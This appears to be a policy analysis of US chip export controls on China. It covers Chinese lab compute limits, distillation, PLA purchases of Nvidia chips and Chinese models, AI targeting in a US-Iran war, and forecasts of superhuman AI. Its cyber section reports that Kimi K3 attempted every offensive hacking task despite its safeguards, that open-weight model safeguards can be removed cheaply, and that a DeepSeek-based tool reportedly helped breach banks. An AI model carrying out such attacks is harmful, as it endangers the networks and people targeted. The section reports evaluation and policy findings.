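Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that limits on both rented and owned compute would inevitably affect training, and that the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model may take longer (TMTPost, *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型*, 2026). Lau expects no effect on inference or cloud revenue for now, according to the commentary *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026). Tencent has also started renting out compute to other companies.

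That combination makes sense if Tencent is short of chips suited to training, because it can serve customers on chips that are too weak or too scattered for a large training run. Its accounts also support the view that money isn't the constraint. Tencent prepaid about 86 billion yuan (roughly $12 billion) in the third quarter, much of it apparently for compute. Free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been plus 16.9 billion without the prepayments.

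EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and regain its earlier pace in 2028. The forecast is about serving customers, so Alibaba and Tencent seem to be short of compute in different parts of their businesses.

Smaller developers face the hardest choices. Moonshot rents computing abroad to train its models, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for Kimi K3. Losing that access entirely could lengthen the time between Moonshot's major models from six months to a year or more, delaying Kimi K4 to about the middle of 2027. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has missed its November target for GLM-5.5. People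 familiar with the company partly blame the new distillation safeguards and warn that the data-centre rule could push the model into 2027.

These statements deserve some skepticism. The news about Moonshot and Z.ai comes from unnamed insiders, and a company that misses a target has a motive to blame Washington rather than its own engineers. Lau had a weak quarter to explain. Still, a listed company has little to gain from telling investors that its main AI model will be late, and several companies with different businesses described the same problem within about ten days.

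The K3 report also changes what that model's success shows about chip controls. In July, analysts cited in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) took K3 as a sign of the limits of American chip controls. If Moonshot trained it largely on rented Nvidia chips, K3 is evidence that the controls left a large gap, and much weaker evidence of what a Chinese lab can do without Nvidia.

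### Did scarcity make Chinese labs more efficient?

Opponents of the controls often argue that the chip shortage made Chinese developers more efficient. The technology executive Alvin Graylin told DW that the curbs had forced them to be "more creative and efficient". Kyle Chan, in testimony to the House select committee on China, likewise said efficiency was more central to research in Chinese labs than in American ones, "largely out of necessity".

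One of Chan's examples is quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each and 0.5 terabytes at 4 bits. Holding it would take 21 of Nvidia's H20 chips at 16 bits and six at 4 bits, and each token would need a quarter of the memory traffic at 4 bits. Moonshot designed Kimi K2 Thinking to run at 4 bits from the start. Quantisation loses some accuracy, and the loss can be noticeable at extremely low precision.

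Examples alone don't prove this, though, because American labs and chipmakers are working on 4-bit formats too, and every company that pays for chips wants to use fewer of them. The training runs in the table also show little or no distinctive Chinese advantage. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about the same as the DeepSeek model of May 2025 on slightly more compute, while Alibaba's Qwen3 beat it by five points on the same amount. The Chinese models may be somewhat better for their size, but distilled data could explain that as well as ingenuity could.

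Even if the argument is right, Chinese labs publish many of their methods, so American labs can adopt them and apply them to far more chips. In the formula, g would rise and R would stay the same. If costs fell fivefold a year instead of threefold, a follower with a tenth of the compute and no new chips would wait 17 months rather than 25. Scarcity would then have shortened the American lead in time but not in compute, and made AI cheaper in both countries. For anyone worried about dangerous capabilities reaching many hands, cheaper AI would be a drawback of the controls, even if China gained no ground.

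Lau said that compute efficiency rises quickly every year and that Tencent had trained its latest model, Hy4, very efficiently, but he still expected the next model to take longer. By his account, efficiency has eased the chip shortage but not made up for it. Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reports that he also expects China's own chip suppliers to fill the gap in time.

### Telling the explanations apart

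A sudden change in chip supply or in access to American models, such as the H20 ban of April 2025, is the best test because the explanations predict different results. Chinese scores kept rising just after the ban, from 142.2 in May to 145.8 in July, but barely moved for about the next five months, while the best American models improved a lot. In July, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 1.5 points below OpenAI's o3, which was three months old. In December, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5, still just below o3, which was by then almost eight months old. Qwen3-Max, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking came out in between and did no better.

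This is what we would expect if chips matter and their effect takes a few months to appear. It isn't strong evidence, because the margins of error are larger than the differences between these Chinese models, and smugglers replaced some of the lost H20s. The stall also ended quickly. Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026, and its successor scored 151.6 in April, while Nvidia was still not selling new H20s in any significant quantity.

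The changes of late 2026 are larger, but the new data-centre rule and the tighter safeguards against distillation came at almost the same time. If the lag grows in 2027, either could explain it. Comparing companies will be more informative, since they depend on rented chips and distillation to different degrees. Moonshot relies on rented chips, while Z.ai has partly opened its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. The agencies accuse both companies of distillation.

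| If the short lag is mostly due to | Then in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Access to Nvidia chips | Moonshot slips much further than Z.ai, and the largest models suffer most |
| Distillation | Both slip by similar amounts, mostly in coding and agent tasks, and recover if they find new American models to copy |
| General spread of methods and falling costs | The lag returns to about seven months within a year, whatever happens to chips and safeguards |
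| Efficiency born of scarcity | Chinese models need less and less compute than American open-weight models with the same score |

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports an argument by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that the abilities of models built on distillation may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has gone further, saying that China "can never get ahead" by distilling. That is plausible for a company that only copies, but it doesn't follow for one that copies to save compute for its own research.

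A controlled experiment could measure the effect of distillation sooner. A university with a few hundred chips could train two copies of an open-weight model with the same compute, one on ordinary data and the other on the same data plus several thousand answers from a stronger model. It could then measure how much more compute the first copy needs to match the second. Repeating this with models of several sizes would show whether distillation reduces the compute needed by less as models grow, which matters because the dispute is about the largest models.

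The lag could also widen for a reason unrelated to either policy. American labs now use their own models for much of their research, and if that speeds them up, Chinese labs will fall further behind even with the same chips and access. A wider lag would be better evidence that the controls work if Chinese releases slow down, as Tencent and Moonshot expect theirs to, than if American releases speed up.

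## Do today's AI models and chips matter to China's military?

American officials first justified the controls by pointing to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), so it is the natural place to test the claim about the stakes. People who argue about the PLA often answer different questions: whether it uses American chips or models trained on them, whether current AI gives an army a real advantage, and whether export controls can deny the PLA that advantage. Anyone who answers yes to the first two and no to the third should think the military case for the controls is weak.

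### What the PLA asks to buy

The PLA advertises some of its purchases online, and most public evidence comes from researchers who collect the notices. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used keyword searches and a language model to find more than 9,000 AI-related requests the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, then read a large subset by hand. One unit wanted a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many others wanted help finding American ships and submarines. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting.

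The contracts that followed give the same impression. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 notices of AI-related awards in the same two years. The awards went to 1,560 organisations, 1,222 of which won only one. State-owned companies and research institutes with long ties to the PLA still won the most.

Some of the notices name American chips. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 procurement records for the data company WireScreen and found a network of 374 companies connected to these purchases. According to The Wire China's report on the same research, PLA units and academies requested specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800.

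Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop the military's access. Tenders alone don't establish that because, as The Wire China points out, the records don't show whether restricted chips ever reached the PLA. Some of the 540 requests also came before the controls on those chips. The case of Sitonholy, a company in Tianjin, is stronger evidence. It won a contract in 2022 to supply data-processing accelerators to a PLA cyber unit, and in 2024 the Commerce Department sanctioned it for acquiring American goods to support the PLA.

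More recent requests are harder to explain by chips left over from the years when sales were legal. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a PLA laboratory that asked in May 2025 for sixteen H100s, a chip Nvidia has never been free to sell in China. The laboratory wanted to use DeepSeek and Qwen models in research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. In July 2024, another unit wanted to rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to offer Nvidia V100s or A100s.

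C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* traces 56 restricted chips to Chinese universities and research institutes, but this is weaker evidence about the military because all the report's examples have stated civilian purposes. A state telecoms institute bought four A100s to manage communications. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal, and had not yet awarded the contract. The university's link to the military is that it has also supplied a design institute owned by a state shipbuilder that makes warships. The terminal project could be genuine or a cover for defence work.

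Small counts like these are enough to show that the PLA has some interest in American chips, but not how many it has. The counts may be far too low, since classified purchases never appear on public sites and Costello found American chips hidden inside servers described as domestic. They may also be too high, because a request doesn't always lead to a delivery. Probasco and colleagues withheld their references because the originals are sensitive and have gone offline, so outsiders can't easily check the documents.

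Even if all 540 requests had been as large as the one for sixteen H100s, and sellers had met every one, the PLA would have received only about 8,600 chips, just over 1 per cent of Epoch AI's middle estimate of all AI chips smuggled into China through 2025.

### Would the PLA rely on American chips?

In July 2025 Jensen Huang told CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* that the Chinese military would avoid American technology because "they simply can't rely on it". He said Washington could cut off the supply at any time and China already had plenty of computing power of its own. An Nvidia spokesperson later told The Wire China that the idea of the PLA relying on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" was silly, and that China had enough domestic chips for all its military needs, "with millions to spare".

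*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren's reply in December 2026 that the only Americans she had come across who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States were people like Huang and his friends in the administration. Huang says the Chinese military wouldn't use it, so on this point they disagree mainly about a fact.

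Huang's reasoning is convincing for a missile or a command network that has to work for decades, but much less so for a laboratory, because an H100 bought last year keeps working after Washington stops the next shipment. Losing Nvidia's support is a nuisance, but universities routinely run old hardware.

The patent record fits that distinction. A Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2025) found 35 patent applications from the previous two years in which academics at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven other defence-linked universities cited A100s. The same institutions filed 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. As late as June 2025, a PLA Rocket Force university described training a system on A100s to detect targets in images taken from a distance. Reuters couldn't tell whether the institutions had bought the chips before the controls, and a patent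 doesn't prove that anyone built the product.

Huang may be increasingly right about equipment that the PLA puts into service. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, read several hundred PLA tenders from 2025 and told Reuters that more contractors now claim to use only Chinese hardware. McFaul and Bresnick found many notices that require it. But according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in November 2026 that Beijing was still trying to evade the controls to get chips for the PLA, because Huawei's and Cambricon's chips remain behind.

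### Models are the easier route

The PLA can benefit from American chips without using them itself, because any unit can download a Chinese open-weight model trained on Nvidia hardware and run it on Huawei's. Washington can't cut off a model the PLA has already downloaded, so Huang's point about reliability doesn't apply.

The evidence for this route is much firmer. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports dozens of PLA procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek's models over six months of 2025. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders, and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes an October 2024 notice requesting Z.ai's GLM models for a military office network, and a January 2026 notice for command-system servers able to run both DeepSeek and Qwen.

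Most of those models depended to some extent on American chips. Epoch AI found that developers used Western hardware to train over 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, according to The Wire China.

Chinese military researchers have also used American models directly, which chip controls do little to prevent. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. The review found that researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own defence systems.

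### What AI changed in the war with Iran

The fullest public evidence on whether AI helps an army comes from the United States. American forces used the Maven Smart System, software built by Palantir, throughout the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets, an officer checks them, and the software suggests which aircraft or missile could strike each one.

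CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

The first-day figure is the weakest evidence of AI's effect, because planners usually prepare the opening strikes long in advance and the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready. The later pace is better evidence, because by then commanders had to keep finding new targets. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a pace of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. It also reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed.

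In an exercise in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. The corps needed about 20 people, while the Iraq cell had more than 2,000. The Iraq cell worked in a real war with the tools of its day, so the hundredfold difference overstates Maven's advantage. But even a tenfold reduction in staff would matter to any army, and particularly to the PLA. Probasco and colleagues say Chinese planners want decision-support software partly to make up for weaknesses in their officer corps.

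Much of the gain seems to come from combining data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the programme, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting information and 3 per cent analysing it. Software that fixes this needs common data formats and years of work, but few advanced chips.

Large language models came after the exercises that produced the 20-person figure. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. CSIS cites an anonymous official who credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. Nobody has published the data behind either number. If the numbers are roughly right, image recognition, which is older and uses smaller models, contributed more.

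Faster targeting is also not necessarily more accurate. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports a preliminary finding that intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base. Officials blamed human error, and it remains unclear whether AI played a part. A faster system using the same map would have made the same mistake sooner. Critics also fear that officers with seconds to review each target will approve whatever the software suggests.

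No comparable evidence is public about the PLA, which has not fought a major war since 1979. The closest is a claim from Xi'an Technological University that its DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters couldn't verify the claim, and the speed doesn't show that the assessments were good. Iran's forces were also far weaker than those of the United States or China. Maven's record there is good evidence that AI speeds up a strong air force against a weak opponent, but much poorer evidence about a war over Taiwan, where both sides would jam signals and destroy sensors.

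### Small models on weapons, large models in headquarters

A drone needs only a small model to recognise a tank. A model with 50 million parameters takes up 0.1 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and a phone-class chip can run it. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, or 14,000 times as much. China makes phone-class chips in large numbers, and they don't need high-bandwidth memory.

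Drones make up a good share of what the PLA wants. Reuters found two dozen tenders and patents for drones that recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human control. Bresnick favours strict controls but accepts in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) that several military uses of AI, especially those based on image recognition, don't necessarily require advanced chips. He says it is unreasonable to expect stricter controls to threaten every part of China's military AI.

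Analysis and planning use large models, but running one takes few chips. The laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s named a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. At 16 bits per parameter, the models need 140 and 64 gigabytes of memory, so three H100s with 80 gigabytes each could hold both. The other thirteen would allow more users or faster research.

A whole army would need more chips, though perhaps not very many. CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users. If the PLA had a system that size, with one user in ten active at any moment and each using an entire chip, it would need 8,000 chips. That is about half of 1 per cent of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

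Training a leading model is the step that takes tens of thousands of chips. China's commercial laboratories do it for their own reasons, so the PLA gets the models without paying to train them.

### Cyber operations

Hacking is the clearest test of whether current models matter to a military, because a model can do the whole task on a computer. Testers can therefore measure its ability directly, and an attacker doesn't need ships, satellites or trained crews to use it.

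In July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the British and American testing institutes assessed the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. The first simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The second has 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

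| Result | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on the simulated network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Tasks with the most severe kind of attack, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 did better than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for hacking, which reached step 11 on average. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly below the leading American models, but that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own once somebody gave it a way in.

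They also listed the limits of the work. The results are preliminary and come from a small set of tests, because the way they had to host the model restricted what they could run. Kimi K3's overall hacking score rests on the 41 tasks alone, so its margin of error is wider than for other models. The simulated network has a deliberate path through it, no human defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. The sample of attempts is also small, and one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

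The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, a version the PLA can't get from an American company. It can download Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive tasks. For the PLA, a weaker model that carries out these tasks may be more useful than a stronger one that refuses them and runs on American servers.

The gap also closed quickly. By September, Anthropic was comparing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with that of Mythos Preview. Anthropic wants tighter controls, but NIST separately called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China. The committees add that anyone can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of compute.

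Criminals may already have used such models in successful attacks. The committees cite public reports that in September and October an attacker breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions within days, using a Chinese AI tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the reports are right, a model weaker than GLM-5.3 has helped breach defended, real-world networks, although it is unclear from the reports how much a skilled human contributed.

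The evidence that the PLA itself has done this is thinner. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The committees quote the same phrases from a notice dated 10 July, possibly for the same project. They also report that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited Z.ai's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026, and have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the two. They don't say what the visitors discussed, and identify no live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek.

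GLM-5.3 complicates the case for restricting chips to deny the PLA such tools. Z.ai was already on the Entity List, and Bresnick notes that it had trained an earlier model on Chinese chips. Anyone who thinks hacking is the main danger has reason to care at least as much about distillation and whether Chinese companies keep publishing their models' weights as about chips.

### Can controls starve an army of chips?

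Nvidia's answer is that military needs are a tiny share of any large country's chips. The argument is simple enough to write down. Let S be the compute China would have without controls, w the share that controls withhold, and M the amount the PLA needs. If the PLA gets first call on whatever remains, it goes short only when

(1 − w) × S < M, or w > 1 − M ÷ S

China would have had about 4 million H100e at the end of 2025 without controls, according to the estimate based on Nvidia's old market share. The controls have withheld about 30 per cent of that. If the PLA needs 8,000 H100e, the controls would have to withhold 99.8 per cent before it ran short. If it needed 100,000, they would still have to withhold more than 97.5 per cent.

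Supporters of the controls have two possible replies. One is that M could become large. If one Huawei chip could run ten hacking agents, the PLA would need 100,000 chips to run a million agents at once, or 7 per cent of Huawei's output for 2026. Military demand on that scale would compete with civilian demand, and Chinese officials would have to choose between them.

The other is that the PLA may not get priority access to chips. In late 2022 a signals-intelligence unit in Nanjing advertised for a few Nvidia workstations as part of a building contract, and PLA units have attracted bids from firms with a single employee. A military with priority access would be unlikely to buy chips this way. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who runs a research centre at the PLA's defence technology university, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". Along with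 the shortages that Costello found, this is the best direct evidence that controls have hampered the PLA somewhat. But the evidence mostly concerns research groups buying on the open market, and the PLA could probably find a thousand chips if a war plan needed them.

Most supporters argue instead that the controls would limit the quality of the PLA's models, no matter how many chips the PLA itself owns. McFaul and Bresnick say that commercial laboratories build China's best models and the PLA adopts them, so slowing the laboratories also slows the PLA.

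| Military use | Chips it takes | What chip controls could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising targets on drones and missiles | One small chip per weapon | Very little |
| Analysis and planning in headquarters | A few per unit, thousands for a whole army | How good the commercial models are |
| Hacking with many agents at once | Possibly 100,000 or more | How good the models are and how many copies run |

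Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford thesis, explains that from the 1990s the United States approved exports to civilian buyers in China and refused those that would directly strengthen its military. As Xi Jinping's government tied private companies and the defence industry more closely together, American officials stopped trusting that they could tell civilian and military buyers apart, and restricted exports to the whole country. CSET's count of 1,560 contract winners supports that decision, since nobody could keep an accurate list of so many suppliers, most of which won only one contract.

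Country-wide controls fall almost entirely on civilians. If the PLA uses 1 per cent of China's compute, roughly 99 of every 100 chips withheld would have gone to civilian uses such as hospitals, shops, universities and chatbots. Kot considers the move to a country-wide policy a major cause of escalation between the US and Chinese governments.

How much a lag in Chinese models hurts the PLA depends partly on how quickly each military adopts new models. If Chinese models trail American ones by seven months, and the PLA takes six months to put a new model to use while the Pentagon takes 18, the PLA would be using models five months ahead of the Pentagon's (18 − 6 − 7 = 5). With the adoption times reversed, it would be 19 months behind.

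Nobody has measured how long either military takes to adopt new AI models. Norinco, a state arms maker, unveiled a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, but a product launch doesn't show that the military has a working fleet. In the American military, the first models on Maven's classified network all came from Anthropic. After a dispute with the company over contract terms in 2026, the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude and had to start fitting replacements. This may have reduced the American lead that the controls are meant to protect.

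Two researchers who have studied the PLA's purchases closely say the controls have only modest benefits. Bresnick describes them as "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time". In remarks published by CSET, McFaul said the range of technologies in CSET's contract data "speaks to our limited ability to really hammer or constrain China's military modernization". Both still want the restrictions because they think even a delay is worthwhile.

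### What is secret

China treats the extent of its military AI deployment as a state secret. CSET's collections contain no classified documents, so they cover only the purchases the PLA was willing to advertise to new suppliers. Secret programmes probably use more and better chips, and probably buy them through state-owned contractors that don't need to post a notice.

Much of the American evidence is secret too. Maven runs on classified networks, and the Pentagon hasn't released data on how often its suggestions were wrong. The House committees received classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex. Bresnick mentions that the administration's nominee to lead the National Security Agency told Congress that the PLA was "aggressively" seeking American chips. Outsiders can't tell whether the nominee was relying on intercepted messages or on the same public tenders that CSET reads.

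Public evidence is enough to reject the broad form of Huang's claim, because PLA units have asked for Nvidia chips by name and kept doing so after the controls. It can't establish how many they received, what share of fielded systems uses them, or whether the chips improved any operation. American intelligence agencies may know some of this. They could publish a range for the number of restricted chips the PLA has without revealing how they got it, much as the Pentagon has long published estimates of China's nuclear warheads.

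## How soon would a lead in AI pay off?

Export controls hold China back most while it can make few advanced chips, and they may hold it back much less once it can make many. A person's view of the controls can therefore depend on when they expect AI to become powerful enough to shift the balance between the United States and China. If that happens in 2028, China will still depend on foreign chips. If it happens in 2040, the United States may have lost sales and pushed customers towards Huawei for years, and its lead may have shrunk before AI became that powerful.

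Let p be the chance that such AI arrives while China still depends on foreign chips, B the benefit of the controls if it does, and C their net cost if it doesn't. The controls are worth having when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (B + C)

If two people agree that B is twice C, the threshold for p is one in three. The one who thinks p is 50 per cent should support the controls, and the one who thinks it is 20 per cent should oppose them, even if they agree about smuggling, Huawei and the PLA.

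### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. Its main milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) reports that all of the group's forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. It gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

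Other forecasters also shortened their timelines. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel had brought its date for superhuman AI forward by about three years. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explained a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier view | View in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
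| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (August 2026) | Likely in 2027 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | 2031 | About 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | At least "the better part of a decade" away (early 2026) | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | Full automation | "Still 30 years away" (title of a podcast episode, April 2025) | Median of 2040 |

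Kokotajlo's date moved by at least a year in under three months, and Patel's by perhaps three years or more. Erdil's seems to have moved too, though the two figures may not describe the same milestone. Full automation is a harder test than replacing AI researchers, so the 2040 date isn't directly comparable with the others. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) allows a fairer comparison. In it, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent. With B at twice C, these estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

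The forecasts are not independent of each other. Lifland and colleagues call a report by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, their biggest source of evidence, and Patel cites it too. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, says METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, reading internal data and interviewing employees. They combined many tests into one score and found that Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. That makes progress 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

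METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the extra speed. Eighty per cent of 0.9 is roughly 0.7, which gives the 1.7-fold speed-up on which Lifland and colleagues base their forecast. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent. Either AI research changed very quickly in the autumn or METR's figure is somewhat high. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (almost no speed-up) to 2.9. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but it cut the supporting evidence from the public version. That conclusion bears directly on how much chips matter.

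Some people who take the report seriously do not fully accept the new dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also complains that many people are only now catching up with evidence they should have accepted months ago. If so, the sudden shift in forecasts is due more to forecasters reacting late than to anything that happened in the autumn.

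Kokotajlo expects that once AI takes over the research, better AI will keep finding ways to use a fixed stock of chips more efficiently, so that each improvement helps produce the next. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be highly confident that this loop would continue that far, and puts the chance at 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years.

### An early date and a late date, set against the chip forecasts

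If Kokotajlo is right, a lag of a few months could become enormous. Erdil described the scenario as roughly ten years of progress in six months, or 20 times the normal pace. At that rate, a seven-month lag would equal almost 12 years of ordinary progress. Even if the burst ended after six months, the leader would by then have systems about a decade ahead of its rival's.

Chinese chipmakers could do little to narrow the American compute lead by 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips that year using Chinese memory, around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. China's computing power would depend mostly on chips it had bought, smuggled or rented, which export controls can restrict. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would widen the American lead from 6 times to 12 times in 2027, the year Kokotajlo expects to be the turning point in the race.

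A very early date, however, weakens the case for new controls. In the runs of Lifland and colleagues' model that match METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Data centre operators serving Chinese customers have until the middle of that month to get a licence under the November rule. Controls adopted now would have little effect before the milestone, and chips already running in China would keep working. New controls would matter most if the decisive years fall between about 2028 and 2030.

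If a lead in AI pays off late, Huawei has time to grow. In Epoch AI's generous scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 alone, four to six times all the compute China could use at the end of 2025. A rough calculation of how much that would weaken the controls assumes that without them China would buy 16 per cent of Nvidia's output, the share IFP derived from sales before 2022, and that with them it would buy none.

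| Year | Made in China (H100e) | Bought from Nvidia without controls (H100e) | Share of new compute withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.1 million | 3.7 million | 77% |
| 2028 | 1 million | 16 million | 94% |
| 2030, generous to Huawei | 12 to 18 million | 16 million | 47 to 57% |

The 2028 figure for China counts only Huawei's chips with Chinese memory, so the true total is at least that high. The 2030 row assumes Nvidia's output stays at its 2028 level, which is almost certainly too low. Even on assumptions that favour Huawei in two ways, controls that worked perfectly would withhold about half of the new compute China could otherwise add in 2030. The controls become less effective over the decade, but more slowly than they would if China became self-sufficient by 2028, as some people expect.

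The table probably overstates the effect in every year, because it assumes Chinese companies could pay for their old share. It also ends ten years before Erdil's median. By then, China may have its own advanced lithography machines, and the lost sales and the boost to Chinese suppliers will have added up for 14 years. Someone who shares Erdil's timeline has a much weaker reason to restrict chips and a stronger reason to care about chipmaking equipment, since the machines China lacks today limit what it can make in the 2030s.

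### Does invention matter, or adoption?

All these calculations assume that the country with the best AI gains the most from it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, disputes this in the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools, electricity and computers, which are useful in almost every industry. Germany led the world in chemicals at the end of the nineteenth century, but the United States overtook its rivals because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and spread machine-made, interchangeable parts through one industry after another. Japan's lead in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s didn't make it the leading economic power either. In Ding's account, the gains took decades and went to the country that used the technology most widely.

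In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the products built on them and from people's use of those products. They argue that use spreads slowly because organisations have to change their routines and, in fields such as medicine, somebody has to show that a system is safe. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings around them. If AI follows that pattern, a seven-month lead on a benchmark means little.

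The podcaster Patel agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. But Patel argues that AI research is an unusual job, because a lab can quickly test whether an idea makes training cheaper or a model smarter. On that view, AI can transform its own development long before it transforms law firms, and the slow spread of earlier technologies is no guide to what happens inside a lab.

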